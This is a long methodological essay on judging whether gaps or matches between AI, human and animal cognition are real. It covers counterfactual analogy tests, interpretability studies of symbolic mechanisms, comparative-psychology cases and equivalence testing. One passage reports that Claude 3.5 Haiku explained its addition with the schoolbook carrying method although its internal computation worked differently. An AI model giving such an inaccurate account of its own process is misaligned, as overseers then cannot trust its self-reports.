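Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the change of alphabet had added an auxiliary demand. To solve such a problem, they argued, the solver has to find the position of each letter in an unfamiliar list, and the models of the time were bad at counting. They used a shuffled alphabet from Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, an earlier critique of the 2023 study. The alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t, and a later stretch of it runs j r q a h v g m. One of the problems was:

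q a h v → q a h m
k w b f → ?

In this alphabet, "m" comes two places after "v". Two places after "f" is "t", so the answer is k w b t. When Webb and colleagues asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the shuffled alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time. It scored 21.7% on the analogies. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, and it used the code to look up letter positions without being told to. When they told that version not to run code, its score fell to 22.5%, so the code accounted for the improvement.

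In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a longer version of their study, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) answered that nobody needs to know that "b" is the sixth letter to see which letter follows it. They also objected that the code turned the letters into numbers, so that an unfamiliar problem became something like 5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9. Webb and colleagues count this in the model's favour, because people also solve hard problems by restating them in familiar terms, and GPT-4 found the restatement by itself.

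The counting reply is strongest for problems like the one above, where letters move two places. It explains less of Lewis and Mitchell's original result, because the simplest problems there required only the next letter, and GPT-4 could nearly always name it. Finding the next letter while also working out the rule may still have been too much for a model that had to answer immediately. Millière and Rathkopf add that people must also keep track of how many steps to take, but can look back at the printed alphabet as they do.

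A different test in the longer study involves no counting through an alphabet. People and models saw a grid of digits with one entry missing and had to fill it in:

| | Blank in the last place | Blank anywhere | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4's score fell by 33 percentage points when the blank moved. Bad counting is an unlikely cause, because GPT-4 easily located the blank in a simple example. Replacing digits with symbols made almost no difference, though it should also have hurt a model that relied on familiar sequences. GPT-4 could evidently apply some rules to unfamiliar material, but only when the problem had the usual layout. These results fit neither a general ability to reason by analogy nor simple recall of the training text.

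Scoring adds a further complication, because a letter-string problem can have more than one reasonable answer. Webb and colleagues give this example in the same shuffled alphabet:

x k l y w → x y l k w
h r q a j → ?

The intended rule is to sort the letters, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also explains the first line, and gives h a q r j. In Lewis and Mitchell's samples of wrong answers, 39% of people's errors followed an alternative rule like this, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. So the percentages above understate how often people and models found a valid analogy, especially people. In the first version of the counting reply, which Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) released under the same title, GPT-4 with code made 50 errors in 120 problems, 23 of which followed a valid alternative rule.

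#### What later models do

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the shuffled-alphabet problems to five newer models. The human figure comes from Webb and colleagues' experiment:

| | Letters one place apart | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
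| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |
| People | | 51.5% |

The altered alphabet is therefore no longer evidence that leading models can't solve such analogies, and OpenAI has already replaced GPT-5.4 with stronger models. GLM-5.3's score shows that language models differ in ability.

We can't tell from these scores who was right about GPT-4, because newer models count better and may also reason better. The shuffled alphabet has been public since 2023, so some models may have trained on it. Testing them on a newly shuffled alphabet would be an easy way to check for this. When Webb and colleagues tried one with GPT-4 and code, its performance hardly changed. Long and colleagues also don't state whether the models could run code.

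### General methods that people don't use

Webb and colleagues concede that running code is not how people solve letter puzzles. Whether that matters depends on the claim being made. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that any substantial difference from the human method shows that a model's solution isn't general. In their view, a model that has learned a method of addition that works for all numbers is competent at addition, even if people learn a different method at school. A model that had memorised a huge table of sums would not be competent, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table.

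In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal paths estimated the total while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The model's method was unlike a human's, but that is no reason to deny that it could add. Its explanation didn't match the method, though, which is a good reason not to treat the explanation as a record of what it did.

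Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities are a reasonable place to start looking, but that resemblance to them should not be a condition of counting as cognition. They are answering the objection that people may be the right standard, since human thought is the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from human text. They would also leave the physical material out of the definition. If the definition required analogical reasoning to happen in neurons, no experiment on a computer could ever find it.

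The opposing view is that some claims do require a process similar to the human one. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, argue that a model does not explain human thought just by matching human behaviour. They recommend also testing the model on the contrasts that separate theories of human thinking, since a high average score can hide failures on those contrasts. Researchers should then compare several models, or remove parts of one, to find out which features are needed to produce the human pattern.

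The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different claims. If the claim is only that a system can reason by analogy, its method matters only insofar as it affects which problems the system can handle. But a method that differs from people's, however well it works, counts against the claim that the system reasons by analogy as people do, and against using the system to study the human mind.

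GPT-4 running code is a useful test of the distinction. Its method was plainly unlike a human's, so the second claim is false of it. The first claim depends on how general the method was, and the evidence is mixed. In the 2024 results, turning letters into numbers worked for nearly all the problems about the next or previous letter. But the model answered none of the 20 problems about repairing a faulty sequence as intended, although 16 of those answers followed a valid alternative rule. It also got 9 of 10 problems wrong when it had to extend a sequence by two places, because it hadn't used code to check the distance. The last two results are reasons to call the method narrow, regardless of how people solve these problems.

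Some abilities are harder to separate from the way they work. Many psychologists define analogical reasoning as matching the relations in one situation to those in another, and by that definition a system that reaches the right answers without representing relations isn't reasoning by analogy. The definition doesn't have to be chauvinist, as long as it specifies a kind of process that something other than a person could have. But if we adopt it, we can't tell from scores alone whether a system reasons by analogy.

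### Evidence from inside a model

Researchers can look for such a process directly when they have access to a model's internal activity. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with Llama3-70B, an openly available model from Meta. The task was to continue a pattern of arbitrary tokens. In one version, the third item repeats the first (ABA), and in the other it repeats the second (ABB). With words, an ABA problem might look like this:

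fox lamp fox
tin rope tin
sky pen ?

The answer is "sky". The model got 95% right after two examples. Since the tokens were random, it couldn't have learned from its training text that these particular ones go together.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the model represented the roles A and B separately from the words that filled them. They compared pairs of prompts such as "fox lamp fox" and "lamp fox fox". Both end in "fox", but "fox" plays role A in the first and role B in the second. They copied the output of individual attention heads at that last word from one prompt into the other. This should change nothing if a head carried only the word, but should make the model start to follow the other prompt's rule if the head carried the role.

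Yang and colleagues identified three stages in how the model does the task. Some attention heads in the early layers turn words into roles, heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next, and heads in the late layers look up the word that fills it. Disabling these heads confirmed that the model needed them for the task. This is good evidence against the lean interpretation that the model only links familiar words, and no test score could have provided it.

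Internal evidence can also reveal a competence that poor performance hides. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) found the same three stages in Gemma 2-2B, a much smaller model, after a single ABA example, when it got only 17% of answers right. Copying in activity from a run with ten examples raised its accuracy to 88%. Part of that gain may have come from copying in something close to the answer itself, since the late heads alone raised accuracy to 67%. The rest of the gain still suggests that extra examples mostly strengthen machinery the model already has. The same heads also grew stronger with more examples on simple letter-string analogies.

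Intervening on a network's internal signals can also expose a shortcut. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the ABA and ABB patterns. In some training sets, each token always played the same role, so a network could succeed by memorising which tokens were As and which were Bs. All these networks scored near the maximum on ordinary test problems. Li and Webb then swapped the internal signal for role A with the one for role B. This switched the answer 98% of the time in networks trained without the shortcut, but almost never in those that had it available throughout training.

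A behavioural test supported the diagnosis. When Li and Webb reversed the tokens' roles, networks that had learned a small vocabulary through the shortcut failed. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed even after training with the shortcut, so both kinds of check are worth running.

Researchers also have to choose between lean and rich interpretations when they examine a model's internal workings. "Symbol", for example, is a rich label that researchers give to a pattern of numbers. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a signal in a large network that seems meaningful but contributes little to what the network does, and may then read human concepts into it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of these methods, reports the same concern about a popular technique for splitting a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which may have no causal role.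 Experiments that change the signal and measure the effect, as Yang's did, partly protect against this mistake.

A mechanism found in one model on one task may also not be used by other models or on other tasks. Li and Webb's networks developed the same first stage as Llama3-70B but then rearranged the stored information instead of using the two later sets of heads. Showing that people solve such patterns in the same three stages would require evidence about people. ABA patterns are also far simpler than most analogies.

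Outside researchers can do this work only on models whose weights are available. To interpret GPT-5.4's 97% score on the shuffled alphabet, they have to rely on tests with new alphabets and moved blanks, and on the pattern of its mistakes.

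## Deciding whether a gap or a match is real

A failure is strong evidence that a subject lacks a competence only if a subject with the competence would probably have passed, and a pass is strong evidence of the competence only if a subject without it would probably have failed.

### What a pass or a failure is worth

The calculation uses three numbers:

- c is the probability, before the test, that the subject has the competence.
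- a is the chance that a subject with the competence passes.
- g is the chance that a subject without it passes anyway, for instance by guessing or using a shortcut.

Imagine 200 subjects, half of whom have the competence, so c = 0.5. If a = 0.95 and g = 0.1, then 5 of the 100 competent subjects fail, and so do 90 of the other 100. Only 5 of the 95 failures come from competent subjects, so a subject that fails has about a 5% chance of being competent. In general:

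probability of competence after a failure = c(1 − a) ÷ [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − g)]

The top line is the share of all subjects that are competent and fail, and the bottom line is the share that fail for any reason. The formula for a pass follows in the same way, by counting the subjects that pass:

probability of competence after a pass = ca ÷ [ca + (1 − c)g]

In the example, 95 competent subjects and 10 others pass, so the probability is 95 ÷ 105, or about 90%.

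An auxiliary demand lowers a, and a shortcut raises g. With c = 0.5 throughout, the effects are large:

| Test | a | g | Competent, given a failure | Competent, given a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.95 | 0.1 | 5% | 90% |
| With an auxiliary demand | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% | 83% |
| With a shortcut | 0.95 | 0.6 | 11% | 61% |
| With both | 0.5 | 0.6 | 56% | 45% |

In the last row, a failure slightly raises the probability of competence, because subjects without the competence pass more often than subjects with it. The first faux pas test came close to this case. LLaMA2-70B did well by giving the same answer every time, while GPT-4 did badly because it did not commit to an answer. In the dispute over the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi, a model that got 99.5% of moves right had less than a 1% chance of listing every move correctly, so a failure barely changed the probability that it had learned the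 method.

Nobody knows these numbers exactly, but researchers can estimate a by testing people who clearly have the competence, with the other side's handicap imposed on them. They can estimate g by running a simple program that uses the suspected shortcut. The starting probability, c, is harder to agree on, and one fair test doesn't remove the disagreement. After a pass, a sceptic who started at 10% should move to 51%, and an enthusiast who started at 90% should move to 99%.

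Repeating a test adds little evidence if the same auxiliary demand blocks the subject each time, while removing that demand adds much more. A subject that fails the test with the demand still has a 36% chance of being competent, but if it then fails the fair version too, the chance drops to about 3%.

### Varying the obstacle

Some obstacles are impossible to equalise. Nobody knows how to make a fish exactly as hungry as a rat, or how many worms a goldfish values as much as a rat values a food pellet. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, recommended systematic variation instead, in which the researcher tests the subject at several levels of the suspected obstacle and sees whether the gap changes.

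Rats rewarded on only some trials usually keep responding longer after the rewards stop than rats rewarded every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, did the opposite. The fish might have differed from the rats only in how hungry they were, so the experimenters compared moderately hungry fish with much hungrier ones. The result went the same way in both groups, so hunger is an unlikely cause. Varying a suspected cause like this is called systematic variation. Testing the same apes' pointing at both 2 and 6 metres would be another example.

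In other cases, the gap closes. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) describes a task in which an animal sees a sample picture and then chooses the matching one from two options. Monkeys that had learned the task with a few pictures could do it with new ones, but pigeons usually could not. Pigeons succeeded with new pictures when researchers made them peck the sample 20 times before the options appeared. A second team's pigeons failed even with the 20 pecks, but another group of pigeons succeeded after the team trained them with three pictures instead of two. Two pictures can appear in only four arrangements, which a pigeon can learn by heart, while three can appear in twelve. With both changes, the pigeons matched the monkeys' performance on two sets of new pictures, including one on which both species did badly.

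The monkeys had needed neither change. Colombo and Scarf therefore think that the main difference in intelligence between animals is how carefully a researcher has to arrange the conditions before an ability appears. The same distinction is useful for AI. A model that solves a problem only with one format and one harness can solve such problems, but less flexibly than someone who copes with any format.

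Bitterman admitted that systematic variation requires a lot of testing, because obstacles to performance can interact. Six conditions with three settings each give 729 combinations. Researchers may be able to run all of them on a model, but rarely on people or animals, so they usually have to test a sample and may miss the combination that matters. Bitterman considered a negative result most convincing when one species shows an effect under many conditions and the other fails to show it under many conditions. For example, rats sometimes reverse a learned choice faster after extra practice on the original choice. But rats usually don't show this effect, so its absence in two experiments with fish is very weak evidence of a species difference.

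### Macphail's null hypothesis

Euan Macphail took doubts about unfair tests to their limit in *Vertebrate Intelligence* (1985). His null hypothesis is that non-human vertebrates do not differ from one another in intelligence, either in their mechanisms or in how well those mechanisms work. He thought humans might owe their advantage entirely to an inborn capacity for learning language.

Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, argued that species are known to differ in their senses, movements and motivation, but whether they differ in intellect is disputed. If a known difference could explain a gap, it is premature to infer a difference in intellect. He added that researchers had repeatedly found abilities in species that had failed earlier tests.

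One of his examples was Bitterman's claim that fish, unlike rats, do not form expectations about rewards. The evidence was that rats slowed down when their reward suddenly dropped from 256 food pellets to 16, and ran even more slowly than rats that had only ever received 16. Goldfish did not slow down when their reward dropped from 40 worms to four. But a later experiment by Bitterman showed that goldfish can link one stimulus with another, which was the ability they were supposed to lack. Researchers also found that rats don't always slow down, for instance when the reward at the end of a runway is a weaker sugar solution. The fish and the rats had behaved differently, but Bitterman's explanation was wrong.

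The weakness of the null hypothesis is that its defenders can always propose another obstacle. Macphail recognized this himself, writing that there is "no finite catalogue of potentially relevant contextual variables". If an untested obstacle is always enough to dismiss a gap, no experiment could count against the hypothesis, and it would be a default assumption much like Morgan's Canon.

Bastos and Taylor (2020) argue in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* that the pattern of existing results across species counts against Macphail's hypothesis. If unfair tests caused all the gaps, distantly related species should differ most, because it is hardest to design one test that suits them all. But great apes, parrots and crows can all find a reward that was moved while hidden in a container, while several mammals more closely related to apes can't. Those mammals succeed when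 they can see the reward move, so they can handle the basic task.

An easier version of a test, known as a baseline task, is one of the best checks on a failure, but it rules out only the obstacles that both versions share. Dogs, for example, can find a reward that they have seen move, but in a harder version, where they had to infer where the reward went, the moving container distracted them. A good baseline for that test would include the moving container but not require the inference.

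### When to stop looking

The formula for a failure shows how much weight to give the objection that some obstacle may remain. Suppose a = 0.95 and a critic proposes an untested obstacle that would stop every competent subject. If there is a 10% chance that the critic is right, a falls to about 0.86, and the probability of competence after a failure rises from 5% to 14%. If the chance is 1%, that probability rises only to 6%. An objection therefore matters more when there is reason to believe it, such as a known difference between the two sides or a similar obstacle in an earlier study.

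A researcher can reasonably stop looking for obstacles that might explain a gap once the subjects have passed a baseline with the same demands, the gap has held while the most likely obstacles varied widely, and no other proposed obstacle is probable enough to change the conclusion. After that, anyone who proposes another obstacle should say which result would show that it matters. The researcher may still be wrong, so the report should name the obstacles that nobody tested.

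### A chimpanzee and sign language

The case of Nim, a chimpanzee whom Herbert Terrace's team taught to sign, meets much of this standard. Neither his vocal tract nor a lack of human company can explain why he never learned syntax. Firestone notes that his vocabulary also stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience.

In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Terrace and three colleagues analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's combinations of signs. Videotapes showed that a teacher's preceding signs had prompted most of what Nim signed. Some signs did tend to appear in particular positions, which resembled early grammar, but the prompting had raised g in the formula, so these apparent successes were weak evidence of syntax.

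Nim was only one animal, and he might have done better with a more stable upbringing, since dozens of teachers came and went during his training. Apes also looked more capable when a test measured understanding instead of signing. In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that Kanzi, a bonobo who had grown up around people and a symbol keyboard, correctly carried out about 72% of 660 spoken requests, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl. This is good evidence against the claim that apes can't understand simple sentences. The narrower conclusion from Nim still holds, because neither he nor Kanzi learned to produce the long, nested sentences that children master.

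### Image networks and sameness

Firestone's example of a gap between people and machines that survived fair testing came from *Not-So-CLEVR* (2018), by Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre. Nine image networks stayed near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. On one of the problems, people needed only six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

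Firestone checked the obvious obstacles. Kim and colleagues had ruled out poor acuity. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and the task had not been tailored to human abilities, since ducklings, pigeons and insects can do similar tasks. He compared the networks to Nim, but limited the conclusion to the kinds of network Kim and colleagues tested.

This list left out practice. The people had been looking at objects all their lives, whereas the networks started with no experience. Funke and colleagues later succeeded with a network that had already been trained on photographs. Ducklings are a partial counterexample, because they need hardly any experience. Bastos and Taylor describe a study in which newly hatched ducklings that had imprinted on a pair of identical objects later preferred other identical pairs to mismatched ones. But evolution had shaped the ducklings' brains,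 and the networks that started with no experience had no comparable preparation.

The later networks' high accuracy didn't show whether they had learned sameness in general. According to *The role of object-centric representations, guided attention, and external memory* (2023), Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found in 2022 that networks trained on one style of picture did well on similar pictures. The networks had learned something narrower than sameness, though, because they often misjudged pairs that looked unlike the training pictures, such as lines or arrows.

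Better training helped networks apply the same-different relation to new objects. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports that two common types of network, both already trained on other images, could do this when the new objects were of the same kind as those they had practised on. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) used meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Designs that had generalised poorly after ordinary training succeeded after meta-learning, so their architecture had not caused the earlier failures.

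How much of the original result survives depends on how broadly it is stated:

| Conclusion | Status after the later studies |
|---|---|
| The nine networks, trained from scratch, failed at these problems | Still true |
| Networks of this general type can't learn to judge sameness | False |
| They need far more examples than people do | Supported, but the people had a lifetime of earlier practice |
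| AI systems can't judge sameness | Never followed from the experiment |

Current vision-language models are much larger and more broadly trained than the models that failed in 2018, so those failures are hardly any evidence about them. The public ARC-AGI-3 game ls20 requires the player to change a pattern until it matches another, and leading models now complete nearly every level of such games. They receive the grids as numbers, so this is good evidence that they can compare patterns but weaker evidence that they can do so from a picture. Researchers could test that directly by showing the models images of new pairs of shapes, drawn in several styles.

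### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

A claimed match needs as much scrutiny as a claimed gap. Suppose people get 40 of 50 questions right and an AI gets 42. The AI's lead of 4 percentage points isn't statistically significant, so a journalist might report that the AI matches people.

The usual approximate interval for a difference between two proportions is

difference ± z × √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂],

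where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions correct, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of answers, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here it runs from about −11 to +19 points. The data fit a clear human lead, a large AI lead or no difference at all. A test this small would also miss most gaps of a moderate size. If the true scores were 80% and 90%, it would find no significant difference about seven times in ten.

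Researchers on animals often word a non-significant result as if it showed no effect. Farrar, Vernouillet and colleagues (2023), in *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, examined 283 articles with non-significant results. Of the 44 titles that mentioned such a result, 37 presented it as showing no effect. Abstracts did this in 63% of their statements of these results and results sections in 41%, so the wording tended to be bolder where more people would read it. Some of the researchers may have meant only that they had not detected a difference. Fewer than 5% of the articles discussed effect sizes, which would have helped readers tell which was meant.

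### Equivalence testing

To support a claim of parity, researchers have to show that any difference is small. An equivalence test does this in three steps:

1. Before collecting data, choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter for the claim.
2. Calculate a 90% interval for the difference, using z = 1.645 in the formula above.
3. Call the scores equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin in both directions.

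The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the procedure combines two tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One tests whether the AI is worse than people by more than the margin, and the other whether it is better by more than the margin.

With a margin of 5 points, these invented results lead to four different conclusions:

| People | AI | 95% interval for the AI's lead | 90% interval | Conclusion |
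|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 42 of 50 | −11 to 19 | −9 to 17 | Unclear |
| 815 of 1,000 | 825 of 1,000 | −2 to 4 | −2 to 4 | Equivalent within 5 points |
| 8,000 of 10,000 | 8,200 of 10,000 | 0.9 to 3.1 | 1.1 to 2.9 | The AI leads, but by too little to matter |
| 700 of 1,000 | 820 of 1,000 | 8 to 16 | 9 to 15 | The AI leads by more than the margin |

Showing parity takes a lot of data. If both sides really score 82%, a study needs about 1,000 answers from each to have an 80% chance of showing that their scores are within 5 points of each other. These calculations treat every answer as independent. If the same person answers many questions, or both sides answer the same ones, the analysis must account for that. Running a model many times on one question also can't substitute for testing it on many questions.

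The margin has to depend on what the researcher is claiming. A 5-point difference may not matter for sorting invoices, but it would matter a lot for spotting tumours. A researcher who picks the margin after seeing the scores can make almost any two results count as equivalent.

Bastos and Taylor recommend Bayesian analysis as another way to distinguish evidence of no difference from a lack of evidence. It compares how well "no difference" and a specified range of differences predict the data. If both predict the data about equally well, the study is inconclusive.

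Statistical equivalence supports only the claim that two groups have similar scores. Both may score 98% because the test is too easy to separate them, or both may score 82% by different methods. If a shortcut gives incompetent subjects a 60% chance of passing, testing more subjects will make the score estimates more precise, but it won't make a pass better evidence of competence.

### A reporting checklist

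A score should also stay similar when researchers repeat the test. Schubiger and colleagues cite a study in which chimpanzees' performance on 13 tasks stayed mostly stable over two years, and another in which monkeys' scores from different sessions agreed rather poorly. If a subject's scores vary that much, one session is a weak basis for comparing it with others.

A report of a gap or a match should include the following, along with the completed audit table:

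1. **Claim:** whether it concerns scores, competence or process, and which people and which version of the system it covers.
2. **Scores:** both results, the number of people, questions and runs, and an interval for the difference.
3. **Margin:** for a claim of parity, the largest difference that would not matter, and when the researchers chose it.
4. **Failures:** the results of baseline tasks, and any other evidence that a competent subject would have passed.
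5. **Passes:** how well a guesser or a program using the suspected shortcut would do.
6. **Variation:** which obstacles the researchers varied, over what range, and how the gap changed.
7. **Repetition:** whether the result held in a second session or on new questions.
8. **Untested obstacles:** the ones most likely to change the conclusion.

The summary of an invented study of circuit diagrams might read: "The model, tested in December 2026 with a high reasoning budget, solved 82.5% of 1,000 new problems. A different adult volunteer attempted each problem, and 81.5% succeeded. The scores are equivalent within 5 percentage points, a margin we set before testing. A program that used the only shortcut we found solved 20%. The result held on a second set of problems. We did not test hand-drawn diagrams or whether people and the model used the same method."
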